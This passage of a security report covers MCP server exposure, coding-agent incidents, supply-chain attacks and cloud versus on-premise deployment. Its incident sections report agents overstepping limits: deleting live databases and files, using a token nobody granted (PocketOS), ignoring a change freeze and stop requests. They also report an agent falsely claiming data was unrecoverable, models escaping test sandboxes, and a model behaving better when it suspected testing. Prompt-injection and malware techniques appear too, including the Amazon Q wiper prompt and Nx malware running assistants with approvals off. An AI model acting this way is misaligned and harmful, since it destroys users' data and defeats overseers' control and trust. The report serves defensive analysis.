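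Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers no longer answered. Padilla concludes that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review. Some of the missing servers may have been running on laptops that someone closed. Only nine of the 41 most dangerous servers had stopped answering, a smaller share than among the rest, so the dangerous ones may be less temporary.

### Why the percentages differ

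Much of the gap between 40.55 and 91.8 per cent comes from different definitions, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Both live scans contain enough detail to calculate each figure under both definitions.

| Study | Servers | No authentication at all | No OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% | 69.55% |
| Padilla | 464 live servers in one round, 414 in the tests | 22.8% of 464 | 91.8% of 414 |
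| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers | 6.8% after correction | Not measured |

The choice of servers explains much of the remaining difference. Padilla's program dropped any server that required authentication in response to its opening message. Servers that use OAuth properly often do this, so the program excluded many servers with OAuth before the count began. The 91.8 per cent figure is accurate for the 414 servers, but it is a poor estimate for MCP servers on the internet as a whole.

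The scans also used different tests. Zhou and colleagues classified servers by how they responded to a connection, while Padilla's 22.8 per cent is the share of servers whose tools anyone could call. Some servers accept connections from anyone but reject unauthenticated tool calls, which may be why Padilla's figure is lower. Kraishan's figure is lower still because the registry includes many servers that run on the user's own machine and never accept connections from a network.

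Many of the counted servers may also matter little. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of the projects on six MCP marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. A percentage of servers counts an abandoned experiment the same as a server with a million users, so it is a poor measure of how many people are at risk.

None of these scans checked for signs of a break-in, so they cannot show how many exposed servers have been attacked. They also miss most of the servers that companies run internally. The pump company's database server would not appear in any of the counts, because it is in no public registry and cannot be reached from the internet. Its developers may have left out a login because they expected the firewall to block outsiders. The owner of the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found had also meant it to be internal.

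## Incident reports on agents with command-line access

None of the scans checked for break-ins, so evidence of actual harm must come from incident reports. Many of the most detailed reports concern agents with a shell, like the one the pump company's developer runs on her own machine. In some cases, the agent did damage without being told to. In others, an attacker got malicious code onto developers' machines, and sometimes that code tried to use the agent.

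### What a shell adds to a fixed set of tools

The pump company can list every tool that its three MCP servers offer and assign each one to a tier, but it cannot do this for a shell. An agent with a shell can start any program on the machine, often a thousand or more, and feed the output of one into another. There are 90 ways to pass data from one tool to another among ten tools, but 999,000 among a thousand programs, and each program also has its own options. If the machine has Python or another programming language installed, the agent can also write new programs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a major one.

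The agent also acts with the rights of the developer's account, so it can use her files, network connection and stored credentials. Cloud services often keep a token in a file or an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) so that she doesn't have to log in every time. An agent fixing a failed test doesn't need those tokens, but the commands it runs can usually read them. A review of what the agent can do on her laptop will therefore miss its access to services on other companies' machines.

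### Why approving commands by name is weak

Many products ask the user to approve each command. Because this can mean dozens of questions an hour, they also let the user approve some commands permanently, often by name. But an approved program can start other programs. The program "find" searches for files, but it can also delete the files it finds or run another program on each of them. Permanently approving Python allows almost everything, because Python can run any code the agent writes. A test command runs whatever the project's test files contain, and the agent may have just rewritten those files.

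Amazon's cloud division, AWS, acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that prompt injection in a malicious file could exploit commands such as "find", "grep" and "echo", which two of its programming assistants could run without confirmation. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise what was happening.

A command's name also doesn't show where the command will take effect. Suppose the developer approves a script that empties a database before each test. The script reads the database's address from an environment variable, which points to a test copy on Monday. On Tuesday she points the variable to the live database to investigate a customer's complaint, and the same command deletes the company's orders. The folder in which a command starts and the account that runs it can matter just as much.

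### Replit and Gemini CLI, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out an agent from Replit, an online service for building applications. The agent could change his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent still had access to delete the data.

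The agent then told Lemkin that nothing could undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. That October, Replit (2025) also began keeping deleted databases for seven days. This helps if an agent deletes a whole database, but not necessarily if it only empties the tables. Most of what is known about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts.

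A few days later, Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. By his account, he had asked it to move the files to a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it gives the file the folder's name, so each file probably overwrote the one before it. The agent had only the access to Gupta's files that the job required. It could have caught the mistake by checking that the folder existed. The AI Incident Database relies on Gupta's report and on what it calls a "purported" record of the session.

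### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. Its loss of a database is the best-documented case of 2026, because both the founder and the cloud provider published accounts. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following sequence on Friday 24 April:

1. An agent in the programming application Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with a credential.
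2. It searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage domain names at Railway, its cloud provider.
3. It used the token to ask Railway to delete a volume, the storage that holds a database. It apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.
4. Railway deleted the volume at once. It contained the live database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too.

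The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began reconstructing the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this account about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway later recovered it from disaster backups that it keeps elsewhere. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery. However, the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss", so a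 researcher who counted permanent losses from such entries would include this one, even though it lasted only a few days.

Crane wrote that Railway did not let customers limit what a token could do, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that tokens can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that PocketOS had created one for its whole account, though he conceded that Railway's screens did not make the choice clear. Those limits control where a token works, but Crane wanted to restrict which actions it permits. A token for managing the live site's domain names would have to work in the live environment, so it could presumably still have deleted the database. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but designed them for outside applications.

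Railway also knew that its API deleted volumes immediately, whereas its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the documentation described deletion through the API as permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. If the delay had already applied there, PocketOS could have restored its database within minutes.

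The delay does not protect against every way of destroying data. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables from inside the database asked for the same help. Railway replied that this was a very different situation because its safeguard protects against deletion of the volume. An agent with a database login can delete tables just as easily.

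Crane emphasises the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. Many news reports of such incidents quote similar apologies. These apologies are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model that is asked for an explanation uses the text in its context to write a plausible explanation, which may be false. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. In the PocketOS case, the deletion request, which both sides published, is much better evidence.

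### Later cases in 2026

In July, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), the agent ran the "diff" command in Prisma, a program for managing changes to a database's structure. The command compares two versions of the structure and can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent supplied the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

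Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated files, so two of the tables disappeared. The site lost its user records, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools, though the developer could restore most of the information from backups and other sources. A person who approved commands by name would probably have allowed this one, because "diff" normally means a comparison that changes nothing. The account comes from the developer's post on Reddit.

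In a September case, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of eleven jobs went well. In the last one, the agent cleared out an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to other locations, in this case the developer's working files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes, along with the stored versions that Git would have needed to restore them. There was no copy on another machine. The developer's Reddit post has since been deleted.

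TechRadar also describes a February case in which Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tested an agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. On her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop. A successful small-scale test is therefore limited evidence of how an agent will behave with real data.

In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television competition, weeks before the broadcast. The backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers had to edit the season again. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said someone had given the agent access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed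 "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts could be true, since a person has to give an agent permission to delete files. No log has been published, so people outside the production cannot tell which command deleted the edit or who issued it.

An agent can also harm people who never used it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to get around a limit on how early people could book. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The report does not establish whether the assistant had a shell, but it used the booking system in a way the gym had not intended.

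### Instructions planted in developers' tools

In July 2025, an attacker altered the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon had given a token in its build system too much access to the extension's source code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used this token to add malicious code, which Amazon's automated process then included in an official release.

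The code contained a prompt that, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), instructed the assistant to delete the user's local files, cloud storage, rented machines and user accounts as part of a supposed cleaning job. Amazon released the altered version to users on 17 July, four days after the attacker says they submitted their change. A syntax error prevented the code from running, and AWS reported no damage to customers. AWS replaced the token and published a clean version. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives a figure of more than 964,000 installations, but this is the extension's total since its launch, so fewer people would have received the altered version.

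A month later, an attack succeeded. Nx is a popular set of programs for building software, and an attacker stole a token that allowed them to publish new versions of it. The theft went through a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows on GitHub. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* dates the malicious versions to a period of about two hours on the night of 26 August 2025. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by a security company that helped victims respond, describes how the malware worked:

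1. It ran on the developer's machine and collected environment variables and tokens with ordinary code.
2. It checked whether the developer had installed the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q.
3. If so, it started the assistant with the approval prompts switched off and asked for a list of files that might be valuable. Most versions of the request forbade the assistant to open the files, which made the request look less suspicious.
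4. It published what it had collected in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account.

This exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. The attacker then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. GitHub hid the first set of repositories within hours, but almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later.

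The assistants contributed little to this damage. About half the victims had at least one of them installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refused more often when the attacker described the task as "penetration testing", an authorised attempt to break into a system. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because, by default, it could look only inside the project's folder. In many other cases the assistant searched only the Nx folder and listed files that weren't sensitive. The assistants helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Since more than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in total, the ordinary code probably accounted for at least 95 per cent of them.

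It is unclear why the Nx attacker used an AI assistant. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* suggests that security software may recognise known malicious code but miss a request in plain English, and that victims' machines may trust commands from an AI assistant more than commands from an unknown program. Nobody has tested these theories on the Nx victims.

### Supply-chain attacks in 2026

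In more recent attacks, attackers have broken in through AI tools or stolen from them, without asking a model to do anything. On 9 September 2026, an attacker took over the release process of dforge-mcp, a package containing an MCP server, and added code that opened a remote shell when the server started. The release carried a valid certificate of origin, because the project's own system had built it. It was the latest version for about 36 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the security company CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organisation.

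On 8 October, malware appeared in a package from Tensorlake, a company that offers sandboxes for AI agents. The sandboxes did not help because the malware ran on the developer's machine during installation, before any agent entered a sandbox, according to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. The malware searched for tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI programming tools. Researchers detected it after about 11 minutes. At roughly 12,000 downloads a week, the package would average about 13 downloads in that time.

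A tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available to users of Cursor for much longer, about 11 hours on 29 October, and affected at most 5,000 people, according to Cursor's notice as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The attacker had uploaded it to Open VSX, an extension marketplace separate from Microsoft's. The extension gave the attacker a way to log in to the developer's machine, though according to Cursor it lacked the administrator rights to turn on the necessary login service on most Mac and Windows machines. It also sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, which showed the attacker which machines were worth logging in to.

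All these attacks required the attacker to get code onto the machine through a trusted package or extension. With a shell agent, an attack can also start with no malicious code on the machine, because the agent can fetch it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, describes a demonstration in which Claude Code tried to fix an error in a project and ran a command that researchers had hidden in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of domain names. The command gave them remote control of the machine. The project's repository contained nothing malicious, so scanning it beforehand would not have revealed the attack. This was an experiment, and it doesn't show that criminals have used the method.

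### How often models overstep in tests

Developers can use controlled tests to measure how often a model exceeds its limits. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

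| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

Something similar happened at PocketOS, where the agent ran into an obstacle and used a credential that nobody had given it for the job. Of the 1,800 scenarios, 39 per cent is about 700 and 3.1 per cent is about 56. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, which is too few to rank them.

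Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the rates for everyday work should be far lower than in the test. Anthropic found overreaching behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored, and in those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. A completion is a single response, and a long job can involve hundreds, so the rate per job would be higher. A company whose agents produce 100,000 completions a day could still see several cases daily, though most might do no harm.

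The improvement from 39 to 3.1 per cent is large, but Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Destructive actions have become rarer in Anthropic's tests too. They fell to 0.8 per cent with Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, from 25 per cent two generations earlier, according to *Overview*, an independent summary of Anthropic's report on the model. But the report, the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, describes a real case at Anthropic in which a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation running on a server. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite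 a specific warning to be careful.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Muncaster (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*. By December, the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg.

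### How far the accounts can be trusted

Most reports of unprompted damage come from the victim, who may not know exactly what happened and may prefer to blame the model rather than a missing backup. Vendors have an incentive to blame the victim. Railway stresses PocketOS's choice of token, while Crane stresses the design of Railway's token system. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, but their technical findings are often easier to check. Other researchers can examine a malicious package, and the Nx malware left its stolen data in public repositories where Wiz and others could count it.

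Incident reports can't establish how often agents cause damage, because nobody publishes the number of sessions that went without incident. Suppose the public hears of 20 serious deletions in a year. That is one per 500,000 sessions if agents ran 10 million sessions with comparable access, but one per 50 million if they ran a billion. The reports also omit deletions that victims repaired or kept quiet about.

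Some of those cases appear on support forums. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo, a Railway customer, reports asking the company's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, after which the agent deleted the database and its storage and set up an empty replacement. The thread shows no public reply. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's agent holds all destructive operations for the user's review. That is hard to reconcile with this report, unless Railway added the review later or the customer approved the change without understanding it.

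The reports are also a poor basis for comparing products. Claude models were involved in the PocketOS, Prisma and junction cases, but this may only reflect how many developers use them. A model with few reported incidents may be safer, or fewer people may use it on live databases.

### Which failures narrower credentials would have stopped

In most of these incidents, several things had to go wrong. The agent or the attacker issued a harmful command, a credential allowed it, and often there was no independent backup or delay. A company can't prevent every harmful command, but it can control what its credentials allow.

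| Incident | Access that allowed the damage | Would narrower credentials have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Permission to change the live database | Yes, if the agent could only read live data |
| Gemini CLI | The user's own files | No, because the task required that access |
| PocketOS | A token for the whole Railway account | Yes, if the token had permitted only changes to domain names |
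| Prisma reset | A login for the live database | Yes, if the agent had a login only for a test copy |
| Windows junctions | The user's own files | Only if the agent ran under an account that could not change the originals |
| Amazon Q | Amazon's build token, then the user's files and cloud account | Yes, if the build token could not change the source code |
| Nx | A publishing token, then developers' stored tokens | Not entirely, but each victim would have lost less |
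| Claude Code extension | The developer's own account | No, but a break-in would have exposed less |

Limiting an agent's credentials helps most clearly when the task does not need the dangerous permission. Lemkin's agent had no reason to delete anything during a freeze, and a comparison of database structures doesn't require access to live data. Limited credentials help less when an agent needs to change the files it damages. Gupta would have needed a copy on another machine, and so would the developer who lost 48,218 files, unless the agent had run under a separate account.

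A sensible arrangement for the pump company would be to give the developer's agent its own account, a copy of the repository and a login for a test database. The agent could still find and fix the fault in the program that calculates late-delivery compensation, but it could not install the repaired program on the live system. The developer would have to do that herself, which takes a few minutes and gives her a reason to read the changes.

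The company also has to remove credentials that it never meant to give the agent. PocketOS had not provided the Railway token for the staging job. The token was in a file that the agent, like any other program running on the account, could read. Railway now recommends connecting agents through its MCP server, which has the user choose which projects the agents can reach and issues short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. But this only protects a company that also deletes its old tokens, because an agent with a shell can still find and use them.

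## Cloud and on-premise deployment compared

Neither the cloud nor a private machine is safe in itself. PocketOS lost data that a cloud provider stored for it, and the developer with the Windows junctions lost files on a private machine. The pump company has to decide separately where to run its assistant's model, document index and tool servers. Each can run in the cloud or on-premise, on machines that the company controls. That makes eight combinations, but four cover most of what companies do.

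Some companies rent a cloud machine and install their own model on it. This is self-hosted but not on-premise, because the company manages the software while the provider controls the hardware.

### What leaves the building in four arrangements

The clerk asks again what the company owes a customer for a late delivery. The assistant finds the contract template, looks up the order and writes an answer.

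If everything runs in the cloud, the company has uploaded all 10,000 chunks before the user asks a question, and the question, the database query and its result all pass through providers' machines. This may add less exposure than it seems if the company already keeps its mail and files with the same provider.

With a cloud model and a local index, the search and the tool servers stay in the building. But the model has to read what they return, so the question, the five best chunks and the customer's order go to the model's provider. Over time this can be most of the store. Suppose 100 employees each ask ten questions a day, or 5,000 in a working week. If each question retrieved five chunks at random, the share that had reached the provider by Friday would be

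1 − e^(−5 × 5,000/10,000) ≈ 0.92

Real users repeatedly ask about the same popular documents, so the true share would be lower. A local index mainly protects the documents that nobody asks about. It protects even less if the company rents its embedding model, because building the index then sends the full text of every chunk to the embedding provider. The company can easily avoid this by running a small embedding model on an ordinary computer.

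When everything runs locally, no data has to leave the organization to answer the clerk's question, but models, software packages and updates still come from outside.

A company can also run its own model and index but use tools that others operate, such as web search or an online project planner. No model provider can then read the prompts, but the operator of each tool still receives the arguments the model writes, which may include a customer's name and price. A project planner also stores the company's records permanently.

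| | All cloud | Cloud model, local index and tools | All local | Local model and index, remote tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the building | All documents, questions and tool data | Questions, retrieved chunks and tool results | Nothing, unless a tool sends it | Tool arguments, and records kept in the tools |
| Outsiders who could read it | Staff of every provider | Staff of the model provider | None by design | Staff of the tool operators |
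| Retention and legal disclosure | Providers' terms, and court orders against them | The same, for text that reached the model | The company's own logs, and orders against the company | The company's logs, plus the tool operators' terms |
| Separation from other customers | Depends on every provider | Depends on the model provider | No other customers | Depends on each tool operator |
| Who patches | The providers | The provider for the model, the company for the rest | The company | The company, except for the tools |
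| Who monitors | The providers for abuse of their services, the company for misuse of its data | The same, but the company also watches its own servers | The company | The company, and the operators for their tools |
| What an intruder gains | At a provider, possibly many customers' data | At the company, the index, tool credentials and the key to the model | At the company, everything, including conversations in memory | At the company, the index, conversations and tool credentials |

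### How long a provider keeps the text, and who can demand it

Retention terms can differ widely between one provider's products. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. It also removes text that business customers send through its API, the interface for other programs, from its logs after 30 days. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise set their own retention period. OpenAI never logs prompts or answers for API customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement. For all other customers, it keeps data longer when the law requires it.

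That exception took effect on a large scale in May 2025, when a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the ordinary API, but not Enterprise, Edu or customers with zero retention. If the pump company had built its assistant on the ordinary API, a contract sent to the model in June would have stayed in storage long after July because of a lawsuit that did not involve the company.

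OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties. OpenAI continued to preserve the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data.

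A separate order required OpenAI to hand over conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the publishers asked for a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers. A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). The sample ends months before the preservation order began, so OpenAI had these conversations because of its ordinary retention. In March 2026 the magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

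OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the 20 million conversations, but such removal works better for names than for facts. For example, a chat about a failed seal at an island's only desalination plant identifies the customer even if it names no one.

A court can also order the pump company to preserve and produce its local logs in a lawsuit involving the company. The company would receive that order itself and could contest it, and until then it decides how long to keep its logs. It needs some logs in any arrangement, because a provider with a zero-retention agreement has no record of what the model read if a hidden instruction in an email causes a leak.

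### When one customer can see another's data

Cloud providers serve many customers with the same software, which has to keep each customer's data separate. Asana, which makes project-planning software, introduced an optional MCP server in early May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could show one customer's data to another. The bug affected about 1,000 customers, and the data at risk included tasks, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection.

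The Asana incident came from a bug, not an outside attack. Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed" their information (quoted in UpGuard, 2025), so it is unclear whether anyone saw it. The exposure was limited to what an MCP user had permission to see, so connecting an account with narrow permissions would probably have reduced it.

Asana described the interruption as maintenance in its public status messages, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). A customer who relied on those messages would have had no reason to check its logs. Leaving monitoring to a provider has this general weakness, because the customer learns of a problem when the provider chooses to announce it.

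The bug was in a tool server, so a company that ran its own model but connected it to Asana faced the same exposure as one that used a cloud model. An all-local system has no other customers, but it still has to keep a clerk's access separate from the directors', and a badly designed cache can break that separation on-premise as well as in the cloud.

### What confidential computing protects

Encryption normally protects data on a disk or in transit. But a processor has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and whoever controls the machine could then read it from memory. Confidential computing uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted with a key held inside the chip, so the cloud provider's administrators and other customers on the same machine see only scrambled data.

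The customer also needs to know what software is running inside. In a step called attestation, the chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. The pump company's software sends the clerk's question only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the one it expects. If the provider has replaced the program with one that copies prompts, the fingerprint won't match and the software won't send the question.

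Protected memory helps protect prompts from a curious administrator or a thief who copies the machine's memory. It also leaves a provider with little to hand over to a court, provided the program stores nothing in readable form. But a matching fingerprint shows only which program is running. Somebody still has to read the program's code to find out whether it is safe, because if it writes prompts to an ordinary log, they leave the protected memory.

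Confidential computing would not have prevented the Asana bug, because the faulty server would have decrypted a customer's tasks as intended and then sent them to the wrong customer. It also does not stop prompt injection, because the model has to read the customer's email in decrypted form, including the hidden line. Any tool the model calls receives decrypted arguments, and the provider can still see when the company sends requests and roughly how long they are. Researchers have defeated some of the chips used for confidential computing by attaching equipment to the machine, so the company still depends on the provider to guard its data centre.

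### Model servers left open to the internet

The best evidence on the risks of self-hosting concerns Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Its API has no login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the usual way of running the official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program) opens the API to the network. Tutorials also tell users to change the default setting so that other computers can connect.

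*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of almost daily scans of the public internet for Ollama servers. The scans found 10,473 servers on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses responded, and more than a quarter of them each did so on only one day.

Published totals vary mainly because some count the servers open at one time and others add up every address ever seen. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, reports a total of 175,108 over 293 days. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reports over 25,000 from a search of the Shodan index in April 2026. The highest figure, more than 300,000, is an estimate by the security company Cyera, repeated in ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). The daily count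 of 16,059 is the best documented, although it misses servers that use a different port or the newer IPv6 addresses.

An outsider who reaches an exposed Ollama server can run its models at the owner's expense or delete them. SentinelLABS warns that outsiders could also ask an exposed RAG system to summarise a company's plans. This would usually require the company to have exposed its retrieval program too, since Ollama supplies only models and embeddings. The researchers found that 48 per cent of the servers advertised support for tool calls, but this does not show that any tools were connected.

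A flaw in the software can still expose the documents to an outsider. CVE-2026-7482, which Cyera disclosed on 5 May 2026, let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory. NewMaxx (2026) reports in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that these parts could include keys and other users' conversations. In a RAG system, the conversations contain the retrieved chunks. Ollama had released the fix on 25 February, so owners who updated promptly were protected ten weeks before the disclosure.

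Few owners seem to update their servers. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions that predated the fixes for five earlier flaws. By the end of the year-long study, between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of these addresses had a repaired version, and 30 to 65 per cent had disappeared. They conclude that servers which stay online are rarely patched. Because the percentages are based on all the addresses, including those that disappeared, the rate among the remaining ones was higher, but at most about 8 per cent (2.9 out of 35). Some owners may also have moved to a repaired server at a new address, which the scan would count as a disappearance.

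Attackers look for such servers. Decoy AI servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, most of them apparently reconnaissance, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026).

However, the scans are weak evidence about on-premise systems. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for almost 47 per cent of Xu and colleagues' observations, so many of the exposed servers were on rented machines. The scans also miss everything behind a firewall, as the scans of MCP servers do, so the counts can't be used to estimate how likely a self-hosted server is to be exposed.

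### Compromised packages and the timing of updates

A company that runs its own system also has to install the software around the model, and attackers sometimes tamper with this software. LiteLLM is a library and gateway that lets programs call many different models. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when building its releases. The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords and sent them to the attacker. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that they also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system.

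PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the service and published a timeline, and because LiteLLM itself told anyone who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems. The number of victims is unknown.

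People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would be roughly 258,000 times in that period. The 119,000 downloads are about 46 per cent of that total, so nearly half of all installations probably fetched whatever version was newest.

Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were unaffected, which favours letting a provider run the software. But people who ran the official Docker image on their own machines were also unaffected, because the image pins the version of every package. A company running its own LiteLLM gateway could have lost its credentials just as easily whether it used a cloud model or a local one.

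PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. This would have avoided both malicious versions, but it would also delay urgent repairs, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets security updates through. Automatic updates can be risky too. In May 2026 NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's automatic updates because the updater had unrepaired flaws. A cloud provider's staff make these decisions for their customers, but with a local system somebody at the pump company has to make them for every component, even when a flaw becomes public on a weekend.

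### Attacks that work in either place

If the company moves everything into its own building, the local model will still read the white line in the customer's email, just as a cloud model would. If the model follows it, other customers' prices can still be sent out in the reply. A local agent with a shell and an internet connection can also send data out. A poisoned tool description and an index without access-control lists are as dangerous on-premise as in the cloud.

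Local hosting makes it easier to restrict outgoing connections. An all-local assistant needs few external connections, so the company can block almost every destination, whereas a cloud assistant must at least be able to connect to its providers.

A company that hosts its own model usually has to use an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, because many leading developers offer their best models only as a service. Whether a model is open-weight is a poor predictor of how well it resists injection, so the company has to check the particular model it plans to use. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools, for example, the most vulnerable model was Amazon's Nova Pro, which is not open-weight.

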